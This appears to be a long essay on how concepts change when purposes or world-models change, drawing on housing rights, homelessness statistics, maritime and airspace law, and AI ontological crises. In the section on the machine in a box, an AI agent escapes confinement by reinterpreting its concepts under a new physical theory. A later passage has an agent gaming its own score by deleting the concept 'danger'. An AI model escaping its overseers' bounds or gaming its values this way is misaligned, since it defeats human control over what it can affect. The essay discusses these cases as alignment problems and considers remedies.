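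In March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected Upside's argument that federal law on poultry inspection overrides Florida's ban. The judges reasoned that Florida was not regulating the company's ingredients, premises or operations, so they did not need to decide what meat is. The ruling concerned only a temporary order against the ban, and Upside was still arguing in a lower court that Florida had unlawfully interfered with trade between states (Fusaro, *Upside Loses One Battle Against Florida Ban on Cultured Meats*). A similar challenge in Texas can proceed, but the judge left the state's ban in place in the meantime. In *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026), Protein Report expects the appeals court's decision to encourage other states.

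Florida's agriculture commissioner defended the ban by arguing that nobody had proved cultivated meat safe enough and that the ban would protect farms. Further safety studies could resolve the first concern, just as medical evidence led people to stop eating the roll-rim, but not the second, since perfectly safe cultivated chicken would compete even more strongly with farmers.

The European list may also change again before anyone has to obey it. In March 2026 negotiators left "burger" and "sausage" off the list as part of a compromise. In November members of the European Parliament were considering proposals to add both words and "nugget", as well as other proposals to relax the rules. Legal 500 expected a first vote by the end of the year. A company that makes bean burgers can't tell from its recipe, or from any study of what its customers believe, whether it will be able to keep the name.

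## Shelter: from a roof to adequate housing

A cave, a tent, a snow house and a spacecraft cabin have little in common, but each can shelter people. A cave may be a natural hole in rock. A tent is a thin sheet that stops wind and rain. The air trapped in snow conducts heat poorly, so a lamp and the body heat of a few people can keep a snow house near freezing point when it is −40 °C outside. A spacecraft cabin keeps air from escaping into the vacuum outside.

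Physicists have already replaced one theory of how walls keep people warm. In 1800 many of them believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, so a householder who had read some science might have said that her walls stopped caloric from leaking out. By the 1860s most physicists had concluded that there is no such fluid and that heat is the motion of particles, but people's houses still sheltered them as before.

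### What a shelter does

A thing shelters someone from a hazard if it meets two conditions:

- it reduces the person's exposure to the hazard to a level they can safely bear;
- it doesn't expose them to something as bad or worse.

Without the second condition, an airtight steel box would count as an excellent shelter from rain, although anyone inside would suffocate. The definition also requires us to say who is sheltering and from what. A tent shelters a camper from a shower but would not shelter an astronaut from a vacuum, and a snow house stops providing shelter when it melts in a thaw.

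New physics can still affect which buildings qualify. In December 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, set off the radiation alarms on his way into work. Investigators found the source in his house, which had filled with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. The house kept out cold and rain, but it failed the second condition. Nobody could have known this before physicists discovered radioactivity in 1896. Watras could understand the problem using the concept of shelter he already had, because he already wanted a house that wouldn't harm his family, just as people who gave up poisonous mushrooms already wanted food that wouldn't kill them.

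### Three and a half square metres

An aid worker who has to house 10,000 people after an earthquake needs something more definite than "a level they can safely bear". Sphere (2018), an association that sets minimum standards for humanitarian aid, provides figures in its handbook. According to *The State of Humanitarian Shelter and Settlements 2018*, the standard itself is that people have living spaces that are safe and adequate and allow them to carry out essential activities with dignity. The handbook then lists signs that a shelter or camp meets its standards, including:

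- at least 3.5 square metres of living space per person, not counting space for cooking, washing and toilets;
- 4.5 to 5.5 square metres per person in cold climates or towns, where the space includes indoor cooking, washing or toilet facilities;
- a ceiling at least 2 metres high at its highest point, or 2.6 metres in hot climates;
- 45 square metres of land per person in a camp, or 30 if people can use shared services outside it.

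A family of five therefore needs a tent with at least 17.5 square metres of living space. If a baby is born, the family needs 21, and a tent of 17.5 square metres is too small. The handbook's figures are physical measurements, but whether a tent meets the standard depends on how many people live in it.

Aid workers often mistake the figures for the standard. Shelter Projects, which publishes case studies of humanitarian housing, points out that 3.5 square metres per person is only a "key indicator" and comes with guidance notes. A windowless metal hut could provide that much space and still be unbearable in a heatwave. Shelter Projects' *The History of Three Point Five Square Metres* says that few people know where the number came from, and identifies a document written in 1971 as possibly the first to publish planning figures for emergencies.

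The figures also stop applying more easily than the role they stand for. In orbit, people float and can use the walls and ceiling as well as the floor, so engineers measure a cabin's volume instead of its floor area. An agent that had learned to identify shelter by floor area and ceiling height might reject the cabin, but one that understood the purpose of those figures could choose new ones.

### Security, peace and dignity

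The 1966 treaty that recognises a right to adequate food also recognises a right to adequate housing. In the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 4* (1991), the committee refused to equate housing with merely having a roof over one's head. It described the right instead as "the right to live somewhere in security, peace and dignity", and later took a similar approach to food. It gave seven criteria for adequate housing:

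- *Security of tenure*: the law protects the occupants from forced eviction and harassment.
- *Services*: they have safe drinking water, sanitation, energy for cooking and heating, and other necessities.
- *Affordability*: they can pay for the housing without giving up other basic needs.
- *Habitability*: the dwelling has enough space and protects them from cold, damp, heat, rain, structural hazards and disease.
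- *Accessibility*: disadvantaged people, such as those who are elderly or disabled, can obtain housing that suits them.
- *Location*: they can reach jobs, schools and health care, and the site is not polluted.
- *Cultural adequacy*: the design and materials allow people to express their cultural identity.

Suppose a family of four rents a small brick house with 24 square metres of floor. It is warm and dry and has a tap, a toilet and electricity. The house easily meets a standard that requires only a roof that keeps out the weather, and its 6 square metres per person exceed Sphere's figure for towns. But the landlord can evict the family tomorrow without going to court, the rent takes 60 per cent of their income, and the nearest school is two hours away by bus. The house therefore fails the committee's criteria for tenure, affordability and location.

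The house could then become adequate without any physical change. Legislators could require landlords to get a court order before evicting anyone, the government could subsidise the rent, and the local council could open a school nearby. If the subsidy later ended, the house would be inadequate again, though the building would still be the same.

The standard of habitability depends partly on scientific discoveries, as the nutritional requirements for adequate food do, but security of tenure does not. People want to know where they will be living next month so that they can keep a job, make friends and stop worrying about eviction, and improving the building does not give them that security.

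Aid organisations have made a similar change. Sphere (2018) announced that its new edition had restructured the shelter chapter to include security of tenure and account for long-term displacement. A family that expects to spend a month in a tent may care mostly about keeping dry, but after five years they will probably also want to know whether the landowner can evict them. The purpose of a shelter can therefore grow because people have to stay in it longer than planned.

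### Who counts as homeless

Two US government departments publish counts of homeless people and disagree about whether to include a family sleeping in a relative's living room.

Each January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) coordinates a one-night count of people staying in emergency shelters or transitional housing, or sleeping in places such as streets and cars. The Post Millennial's *HUD reports record drop in US homelessness* gives the total for January 2026 as 698,425, down from 745,652 a year earlier.

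The Department of Education collects figures from public schools, which must identify pupils who lack a "fixed, regular, and adequate" place to sleep. These include children who are *doubled up*, meaning they share someone else's housing because their family has lost its home or can't afford one. Schools identified 1,553,989 homeless pupils in 2024–25 (Inland News Today, *Number of homeless students hit historic high, federal data shows*, 2026). That was about one pupil in 32, the highest share since national reporting began in 2004–05 (Modan, *More students are homeless as districts face enrollment and budget losses*, 2026).

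Schools therefore found more than twice as many homeless pupils as HUD found homeless people of all ages. Definitions explain only part of the gap, because schools count every homeless pupil they identify during a year, while HUD counts people on one night. The 2023–24 breakdown in the National Center for Homeless Education's *Education of Children and Youth Experiencing Homelessness in the United States* (2026) shows the effect of the definitions more clearly, because it records where pupils were sleeping when schools first identified them.

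| Where the pupils slept | Number of pupils | Would HUD include them? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled up | 1,150,630 | No |
| Shelters and transitional housing | 196,812 | Yes |
| Hotels or motels | 132,010 | Only if a charity or the government pays |
| Unsheltered, such as in cars or parks | 67,536 | Mostly |
| Not reported | 1,203 | Unknown |

About 74 per cent of the pupils were doubled up, so the schools' total would fall by nearly three-quarters if they followed HUD in not counting these pupils as homeless. The shelter and unsheltered rows add up to about 264,000. HUD counted nearly 150,000 children in January 2024, during the same school year. The remaining difference is much smaller, and the longer period that schools cover probably explains much of it.

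Each definition suits the job officials use it for. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that Congress directed HUD to collect data on homelessness, and that federal agencies fund housing and services for homeless people. *2025 Homelessness Estimates* (2026), from the charity Community Solutions, describes the January count as a main benchmark for federal funding decisions. A city deciding how many emergency beds to provide needs to count the people who would otherwise sleep outside, but not a boy who has his aunt's sofa for the night.

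He may well need help from his school, though. If his family moves to another relative's flat across town, he might have to change schools, but the law gives him the right to stay at his old one if that is in his interest. The National Center for Homeless Education reports that 47.7 per cent of homeless pupils were chronically absent in 2023–24 and that only 70.1 per cent finished high school in four years. These figures cover all homeless pupils, so they don't show how badly doubling up affects a child compared with living in a shelter.

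The choice of definition also affects what counts as progress. If a city persuades a family to leave a shelter and move in with relatives, HUD's next count will be lower, but the children's school should still count them as homeless. Nationally, HUD's count fell by about 3 per cent between January 2024 and January 2025, while the schools' count for 2024–25 was slightly higher than the year before. Barbara Duffield, who runs the advocacy group SchoolHouse Connection, attributed part of the increase to temporary pandemic funding that had helped schools find homeless pupils.

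Family Promise's *The State of Child and Family Homelessness in the United States* favours the schools' definition because it better matches what many families go through. That is a good reason to use it when planning help for families, but it doesn't make HUD's definition wrong. Amy Willis, of the education office in Santa Barbara County, California, respected both definitions when she said that most of the county's homeless pupils were "not actually unhoused". KSBY's *Thousands of Santa Barbara County students face housing instability*, which quotes her, reports that about 95 per cent of them were doubled up.

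### A house that floated

American judges faced a similar question about a dwelling whose physical features were hardly in dispute. Fane Lozman lived in Florida in a floating plywood house, 60 feet by 12, kept afloat by an empty space beneath its floor. It had a sitting room, a bedroom, a kitchen and French doors, but no engine or rudder. In 2006 he had it towed to a marina owned by the city of Riviera Beach. After several disputes with him, the city sued the house itself for unpaid fees and trespass. Maritime law allows such suits against ships so that a court can seize a ship before it leaves with debts unpaid. The lower courts treated the house as a vessel, and the city bought it at auction and had it destroyed.

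Federal law defines a vessel as any craft or contrivance "used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on water". *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013) concerned a house that could float and that tugs had towed considerable distances. If that were enough to make it a vessel, almost anything that floats would be one. The Supreme Court gave a washtub and a door taken off its hinges as examples of things that can float with a load but are not vessels.

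The court decided by seven votes to two that Lozman's house was not a vessel either. The test was whether a reasonable observer, looking at the structure's physical features and activities, would consider it designed to a practical degree for carrying people or things over water. The house couldn't steer or propel itself, and its rooms looked like those of an ordinary home. The majority also considered the purpose of maritime law. Rules for inspecting ships and protecting sailors make sense for craft that regularly carry people and cargo, but would have had little point for Lozman's house.

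Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented. She agreed that a merely theoretical ability to carry something is not enough, but thought the "reasonable observer" added a vague and subjective element to a test that courts had managed to apply without it. She would have sent the case back for more evidence about what the house could do. The majority answered that its test relied only on objective evidence of purpose, not on what an owner secretly intended.

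A test based only on physical capability is clearer, but it counts a washtub as a vessel. Asking what something is practically designed for excludes the washtub, but owners of houseboats that travel once or twice a year may be unable to predict how a court will rule. Sotomayor's alternative would not have removed this uncertainty, because judges would still have to decide how much carrying is practical. Everyone agreed that the house served as Lozman's shelter. Judges disagreed because it could also serve, though only barely, as transport.

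### A changed concept or an additional one

One could reply that the concept of shelter has not changed, and that the committee only added a second concept, "adequate housing". There is good evidence for this, since the committee used "shelter" for the narrower idea and "housing" for the wider one. In a 1990 comment, it had said that a state in which many people lack "basic shelter and housing" is on the face of it failing in its duties. A tent was a shelter before 1991 and still is. On this view, the brick house didn't drop out of any class, because it is still a shelter and had never been adequate housing. The committee could also say that the treaty had always required security of tenure, and that it had only explained what "adequate" meant.

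This reply seems right about the word "shelter", which has kept its meaning and still applies to much the same things. But it doesn't show that the goal governments had committed to stayed the same. A housing minister who in 1990 understood her duty as putting a roof over everyone's head could have built enough huts and been done. If she accepted the committee's interpretation a year later, she would have to start work on rents and evictions. She would still have the same concept of a hut and what it does, but she could no longer use it to judge when her work was finished. An artificial agent instructed to "shelter everyone" would have no reason to notice the difference and would go on building huts.

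The reply works less well for "homeless". In an Act of 2001, Congress explicitly included doubled-up children in the definition that schools use, without introducing a new word for them. HUD and the schools now apply the word to different groups of people. We could say that "homeless" has two senses, but a politician who promises to halve homelessness still has to say which she means.

Adding a concept is safer than replacing one, because officials still need the old distinction. Suppose a city has one spare room on a freezing night and two families who need it. One family is sleeping in a car, and the other lives in an overcrowded flat and their landlord may evict them next month. Neither has adequate housing, so an official with only that concept could not tell which family to help first. If she also asks who has shelter tonight, she will give the room to the family in the car.

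## Land ownership after the aeroplane: redrawing a concept by its purpose

When governments widened the right to housing, they changed its purpose while the buildings stayed the same. By contrast, aeroplanes did not change the purpose of owning land. Landowners still wanted to live, farm and build on it, but they and their lawyers now had to decide how far up their ownership extended.

English and American lawyers had a Latin maxim about land ownership, *cujus est solum, ejus est usque ad coelum*, meaning that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it up to the heavens. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that land had "an indefinite extent, upwards". Before flight, disputes about the space above a plot concerned things like a neighbour's overhanging eaves, so nobody had to ask how high a farm extended. A surveyor could describe the farm completely by drawing its outline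 on a map.

### A chicken farm under a flight path

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Causby* (1946) concerned the Causbys, a family who kept chickens on 2.8 acres outside Greensboro, North Carolina. Their house stood less than half a mile from the end of a runway, and in May 1942 army and navy planes, including heavy bombers, began using the airport. The approved landing path crossed the farm at 83 feet, 18 feet above the tallest tree. The noise and the glare of the lights kept the family awake. About 150 chickens died from flying into the walls in fright, as many as ten in a day. The Causbys gave up the business and claimed compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

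The government answered that Congress had given everyone a right to fly through the country's "navigable air space". Its pilots had followed an approved path without touching the land, and it denied that the Causbys owned air they had never built in.

Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the majority, rejected both the maxim and the government's argument. If landowners owned the sky, every transcontinental flight would expose the airline to countless trespass suits. But an owner who controlled none of the air couldn't put up a building, plant a tree or even run a fence. Douglas concluded that landowners own at least as much of the space above the ground as they can occupy or use in connection with the land, even if they have built nothing in it. He called this space the "immediate reaches". People leave gaps between buildings for light and air, and he thought the Causbys used the air above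 their farm in a similar way. He also compared the planes to an elevated railway at the same height, which would take part of the property even if none of its supports stood on the land.

In the ruling, Douglas declined to say exactly where the immediate reaches ended, the airspace that belongs to the landowner. Flights take property only if they are low and frequent enough to interfere directly with the owner's use and enjoyment of the land. The public's navigable airspace began at the minimum safe altitude, which for airliners was 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night. The planes at 83 feet were far below it.

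The justices ruled five to two that the government had taken some of the Causbys' property. But they set aside the $2,000 that a lower court had awarded, because that court had not established what the government had taken, including how often and how low its planes could fly over the land and whether the right to do so was permanent.

The word "ownership" and its role of letting people use their land securely both survived all this. The concept's extension shrank, because landowners lost any claim to nearly all the air above their land. The concept also became a less certain guide to action. A farmer could still rely on it when she built a barn, but if a plane crossed her field at 300 feet, she couldn't tell whether to object.

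Justice Hugo Black dissented, although he didn't dispute what land is for. He thought that noise and glare were at most a nuisance, and that nobody would accuse drivers on a noisy road of taking possession of the houses beside it. He would have left the air out of ownership and let Congress decide what landowners were owed, because it could adjust the rules as aviation grew, whereas a constitutional right would be hard to change. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Douglas's colleagues had expected a narrow opinion, but he extended the family's claim to the air above their property. People who agree about a concept's purpose can therefore disagree about how to redraw it.

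Governments drew the boundary differently for their own territory. They expect foreign military planes to have permission to enter at any altitude, because a bomber at 30,000 feet can threaten a country even if it disturbs nobody on the ground. Satellite operators don't ask permission to pass overhead, and no treaty sets the height at which a country's airspace ends.

### Drones below 400 feet

Drones have reopened the question because they fly in the range that Douglas left undefined. The Federal Aviation Administration generally limits them to 400 feet. Skorup points out in *Developments on Drones, Air Rights, and Takings* that courts have still not defined the immediate reaches. In 2020 GAO, which investigates for Congress, listed property rights in low airspace among the unresolved legal issues about drones. Landowners can't be sure they have such rights at all, because drone proponents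 question whether this part of the Causby ruling binds later courts, according to JD Supra.

Khaleej Times' *Fast delivery vs peace and privacy* (2026) describes Amazon's drone deliveries in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas. The 83-pound drones fly out at an average height of 225 feet between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. One resident counted 52 overhead on what she called a slow day, three of them between 150 and 170 feet. Another can hear them indoors with the television on. Amazon compares the noise to a window fan on low and says that fewer than 1 per cent of this year's inquiries about the service concerned noise. That figure is hard to interpret because most inquiries may come from customers, and the people living under the flight paths may not be customers.

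Douglas's test doesn't give the residents a clear answer. Fifty-two flights a day is frequent, but 150 feet is nearly twice as high as the bombers flew, and a delivery drone is far quieter than a bomber. The Fifth Amendment restricts only governments, so residents who sued Amazon would need another legal basis, such as trespass or nuisance.

Some of them want to protect a use of land that did not come up in 1946. The drones carry cameras for navigation, and the resident who counted them worries that Amazon could see someone sunbathing. Amazon says it encrypts the images and uses them only for safety and customer service. A silent drone could film a garden without stopping anyone from growing vegetables there. If using land includes being unobserved on it, an owner needs protection up to the height from which a camera can see her clearly, which depends on the lens. In WBRZ's *Residents share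 privacy concerns over drone use*, a homeowner in Baton Rouge asks "how high off the ground do we own". A local drone operator replies that the legal question is whether the pilot intends to spy on the property, though he is a businessman and his account of the law is not a court ruling.

Farmers in eastern Indiana saw unfamiliar drones over their land, and bird flu appeared in their chicken flocks the following week. That timing is weak evidence that drones carried the virus, but the farmers persuaded legislators to act. According to Baumgarth's *Indiana law targets unauthorized drones amid farm safety concerns* (2026), the resulting law makes it a crime to fly an unauthorised drone over someone else's property without consent. Indiana Public Media's *Rural Hoosiers lean on the law to fight drones* (2026) describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on using drones to harm or harass farm animals.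 The two descriptions differ much as the old maxim and Douglas's test do. Under Baumgarth's description, crossing the boundary is enough for an offence, while under Indiana Public Media's the pilot must also interfere with the farm.

Federal officials have yet to settle how drones will share low airspace. The FAA's *Restricting Drones Near Critical Infrastructure Sites* (2026) proposes letting operators of certain sensitive sites ask the agency to restrict flights overhead, which would not help an ordinary homeowner. On 10 July, a broader rule on drones that fly beyond their operator's sight reached the White House office that reviews regulations (Commercial UAV News, 2026). It was still under review on 1 December, six days before its legal deadline (DroneLife, 2026). Meanwhile, cities have turned to zoning, which lets them control where companies put delivery hubs even though federal authorities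 control the air.

Property developers may supply the missing numbers themselves. National Law Review's *The Next Frontier in Planned Communities* advises them to reserve flight corridors before selling any plots, and to record each corridor's outline on the ground and its lower and upper height limits. A buyer's deed could then state the height at which someone else's right to fly begins.

### Flatland and the purpose of a wall

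The proposal that agents should revise their concepts according to reward draws on the airspace case. It treats concepts as tools for obtaining reward, so an agent that discovers a dimension its concepts left out should extend them in whatever way best serves its existing values.

In a thought experiment, the inhabitants of Flatland, a two-dimensional world, draw a rectangle around an area that nobody may enter, then discover that space has a third dimension. They could suppose that the rectangle's walls go up for ever, that the walls stop at some height, or that the area has a roof. They can't work out which is right from the rectangle alone, but they may be able to from their reason for drawing it. If the area contains monsters that eat Flatlanders, for example, they should find out how high the monsters can reach.

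If nobody remembers the reason, the Flatlanders are in a worse position. They could extend the walls upwards forever, but to judge how well that works they would need examples of safe or dangerous places in the new dimension. They could instead choose the simplest extension, but which rule is simplest depends on the language used to state it, and a rule that is short in a computer's language may seem bizarre to a person.

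Many new dimensions cause no trouble. Young children judge how much juice a glass holds by the height of the juice, until they learn at about five to distinguish height from volume. Learning this rarely upsets them, and at most makes them better at choosing the glass with more juice, because hardly anything they value depended on confusing the two.

The argument for treating concepts as tools comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents can group situations by the rewards they lead to. Suppose a stack of money lies fifty steps away. Whether it is in front of the agent or behind makes little difference, so a single concept, "within reach", can cover both cases. Whether the money is on the Moon or at another star makes no difference to what the agent can do, so "out of reach" can cover both.

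In 2015 researchers at DeepMind described a program that had learned to play 49 Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the program's internal representations of two screens tended to be close together if it predicted similar future scores from them, even when the screens looked different. This supports the argument only weakly, because the researchers had trained the program to estimate future scores. It also doesn't show that the program had a concept of a ship that it could have reused if the ship had started firing downwards.

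Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore (2023), in *Conceptualization for intended action*, describe human concepts in a similar way. They compare a concept to a handle that lets a person direct an action at a whole set of objects, and suppose that people keep adjusting their concepts based on how useful they turn out to be. Their model is theoretical, though they hope to make it testable, so it isn't experimental evidence for the proposal.

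Supporters of the proposal accept that people also form concepts out of curiosity and by noticing which things go together. But people are curious about different things, which supporters say suggests that rewards influence curiosity too. Critics think this concedes too little. Even if something like reward strengthens the connections between individual brain cells, the resulting concept may not be useful to the whole person. A concept that serves one reward may also be useless for the next, as when an agent has grouped foods only by energy.

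### The physicist's lunch and the machine in a box

Some physical theories do not treat location as fundamental. A physicist who accepts one of them still goes to lunch and still avoids stepping out of a sixth-floor window, even if "down there" has no precise meaning in her theory. Supporters of the proposal explain her behaviour by her rewards. She will still feel hungry if she doesn't eat, however she redescribes the world, so she keeps using everyday concepts for everyday purposes.

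Critics reply that quantum mechanics doesn't imply that food has no location. Their objection makes the example less dramatic but doesn't change its conclusion that the physicist should go to lunch.

An artificial agent may have no equivalent of hunger to correct it when its concepts change. Suppose programmers have taught it to stay inside a box, which they described using classical physics. It then adopts a theory in which location is not fundamental and finds a way to affect the outside world that the old description didn't rule out. Supporters of the proposal would define its reward over the old model, so that it would see no benefit in escaping by redefining its concepts. They admit they have no rigorous account of how to do this. The programmers would still have to choose the right reward and make sure the agent got it only for outcomes it believed were real, since otherwise it could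 imagine them.

Another remedy is to include the reason in the instruction. The programmers might ask the agent to stay in the marked area so that they know what it can affect. If it learned a new way of moving, it could check whether they would still know what it can affect. This defines the marked area by its role and gives the agent something to consult, as the monsters did for the Flatlanders. But the programmers may have forgotten to mention other reasons, such as protecting the equipment in the next room.

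### When the values use the old concepts

Douglas could use the purpose of land ownership to redraw the concept because that purpose wasn't defined in terms of height. Farming, building and sleeping meant the same after the aeroplane as before. But suppose a landowner valued owning her land up to the heavens for its own sake, and then learned that the Earth turns and that there is no heavenly sphere for her column of air to reach. She couldn't use that value to decide where her property should end, because she would no longer know what it required.

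The whole proposal faces a serious objection. An agent in an ontological crisis is supposed to choose new concepts by how well they fulfil its values, but the crisis arises because those values are no longer well defined.

Supporters answer that most crises do not change people's core values. They think people ultimately want to feel loved, safe and competent, and that these feelings come from parts of the brain that are fairly isolated from the rest of a person's beliefs. The isolation would be useful, since someone who could easily talk himself into feeling loved might overlook a plot to kill him. The system might begin with something as simple as an infant's drive to make its parents smile, and later learn to recognise subtler signs of affection. A person who lost her belief in atoms would still feel safe or threatened, so she could build new concepts around those feelings. An athlete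 who can no longer compete could find another way to feel competent.

This answer avoids the circle, but it is speculation about the brain, and its supporters present it as a guess. It also resembles defining an agent's goal by its inputs, which de Blanc rejected. A mother wants her child to be safe, and a drug that made her feel sure of it would not give her what she wants. Feelings also depend on beliefs more than the answer allows. A widow may feel less alone because she expects to meet her husband in heaven, and losing that belief would directly affect the feeling. Supporters allow one exception, for people who examine their own minds closely enough to challenge the assumptions behind their feelings.

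Another answer accepts the circularity and tries to make it harmless. Suppose an agent assigns a value V to each of its concepts, and f measures how strongly a situation activates each concept. The situation's worth is then the sum of V × f over all the concepts. Standing near a lion might fully activate "tan" (worth 0), "lion" (worth −2) and "danger" (worth −10), for a total of −12. Concepts can be judged good or bad only relative to such values, which are themselves attached to concepts. For example, people can't prioritize civil rights without believing that such rights exist, and they couldn't have wanted to explore other planets before knowing about them.

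An agent that judged new concepts by its score after adopting them could cheat by deleting "danger", which would raise its score from −12 to −2 without removing the lion. The agent should instead use its present concepts and values to predict and judge what would happen if it made the change. It would then foresee that without the concept of danger it would be more likely to be eaten. For the same reason, most people would refuse a pill that would free them of all concern for others, even though they would be content after taking it. The agent would build up its concepts gradually, making only changes that were acceptable by the concepts and values it already had.

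This procedure suits small changes, in which most of the old concepts still work. It doesn't help an agent whose whole model of the world has been replaced at once, because the agent has no working concepts left to judge the new one with. A series of small changes may also add up to a large one that the agent would have rejected if it had been proposed in a single step.

### Faith, bets and souls

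AI researchers disagree about how many human values would survive such changes. Pessimists start with examples of values that might not. Someone who disapproves of betting may learn enough about probability to see every choice under uncertainty as a bet, including getting out of bed, and then struggle to keep disapproving. Someone who values faith in God may struggle to keep valuing it after concluding that God doesn't exist.

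Pessimists expect the same of many values. On their view, evolution gave people a few innate drives, people learned rough rules for satisfying them, and values are those rules applied more widely. Such rules tend not to fit a much more accurate picture of the world. Personal identity might matter less to minds that could copy themselves freely. Happiness might make less sense as a goal if it turned out to be mainly a signal that things had gone better than expected.

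The betting example is weak. Buying groceries and staking a month's wages on a horse both involve uncertainty, but the bet risks a much larger loss, and that may be what the person disapproved of. She could keep her value by describing it better. The account of happiness is also doubtful, since people enjoy a favourite singer even when they know exactly how well she will sing. In any case, a person can want more happiness without thinking it is a basic ingredient of the universe, just as she can want more tables.

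Optimists go further and hold that changes of ontology never damage a real value. They think that a person whose value seems to have lost its object is in one of three positions:

- She cares about the object so much that she refuses to stop believing in it.
- She had really valued something that went with it, such as a sense of purpose, and can now pursue that directly.
- She had never valued it for its own sake, and had only found it a useful means to something else.

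Their best example is the value of other people. Many people who once believed in immortal souls came to think that a person is a collection of atoms, but they went on caring about others.

They also compare God to a cake. A boy looks forward to a cake his mother has promised, then comes home to find she had no time to bake it. He still values cake. Similarly, a former believer might still be someone who would value God if there were one. But many believers think God makes other things good, and the comparison leaves this out. If a woman values kindness only because God commands it, she loses her reason to be kind when she loses her faith. Optimists answer that kindness was never one of her basic values, only a way of obeying God.

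Suppose, though, that a robot cares only about pleasant experiences and learns that no being in its universe can have any. Its values no longer give it a reason to do one thing rather than another, even if optimists are right that those values are intact and the universe simply contains nothing of value.

The example of souls is also less clear than it looks. Many medieval believers never changed their minds, and later generations grew up with different beliefs. A devout man may be unable to imagine himself without faith, and may refuse to accept an unbelieving future self as his successor. Optimists suspect that religions encourage this attitude to keep their followers, and point out that people who leave often deny that they lost what mattered. Neither the believer's testimony nor the former believer's settles the question, because each judges by the values he holds at the time. Others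 may keep God at the centre of their lives as an idea, much as mathematicians care about infinite numbers that correspond to nothing physical.

Some optimists suggest defining values as whatever survives a change of ontology. The claim that values survive such a change would then be true by definition, but it would no longer help anyone predict which of an agent's goals will last.

### What the ancestors wanted

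Even when a value survives, its owner may be able to restate it in several ways. Imagine a family that does nearly everything in order to make its ancestors happy, and then stops believing that the ancestors are still around. It could respond in at least four ways:

1. Give up whatever it did for the ancestors and keep only the few values that had another basis.
2. Go on valuing all the same things for other reasons or for their own sake.
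3. Go on valuing them as ways of making the ancestors happy, in a more abstract sense that doesn't require anyone to notice.
4. Keep most of them, but revise those where ancestor worship had distorted the family's judgement.

Suppose the family tends its graves, refuses to sell a field that belonged to the grandfather, and won't let its children marry into a family he quarrelled with. The first response would end all three customs, while the second and third would continue them. The fourth might keep the customs about the graves and the field but allow the marriages.

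The second and third responses have the same implications for everything the family has done so far, but they could differ if a hospital offered to buy the field. If the family values keeping the field for its own sake, it has to weigh that against the good the hospital would do. If it wants to do what would have pleased the grandfather, it has to ask whether he would have sold to a hospital, and the relatives who remember him may disagree about that.

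An artificial agent that had learned the family's values by watching them would have equally good evidence for both versions. It could try to learn the family's own concepts, adjust them only in ways the family would endorse on reflection, and ask the family when the two versions would lead to different decisions. That seems safer than the agent choosing a version on its own. But the family may not have an answer ready, because nobody needed one until the hospital made its offer.
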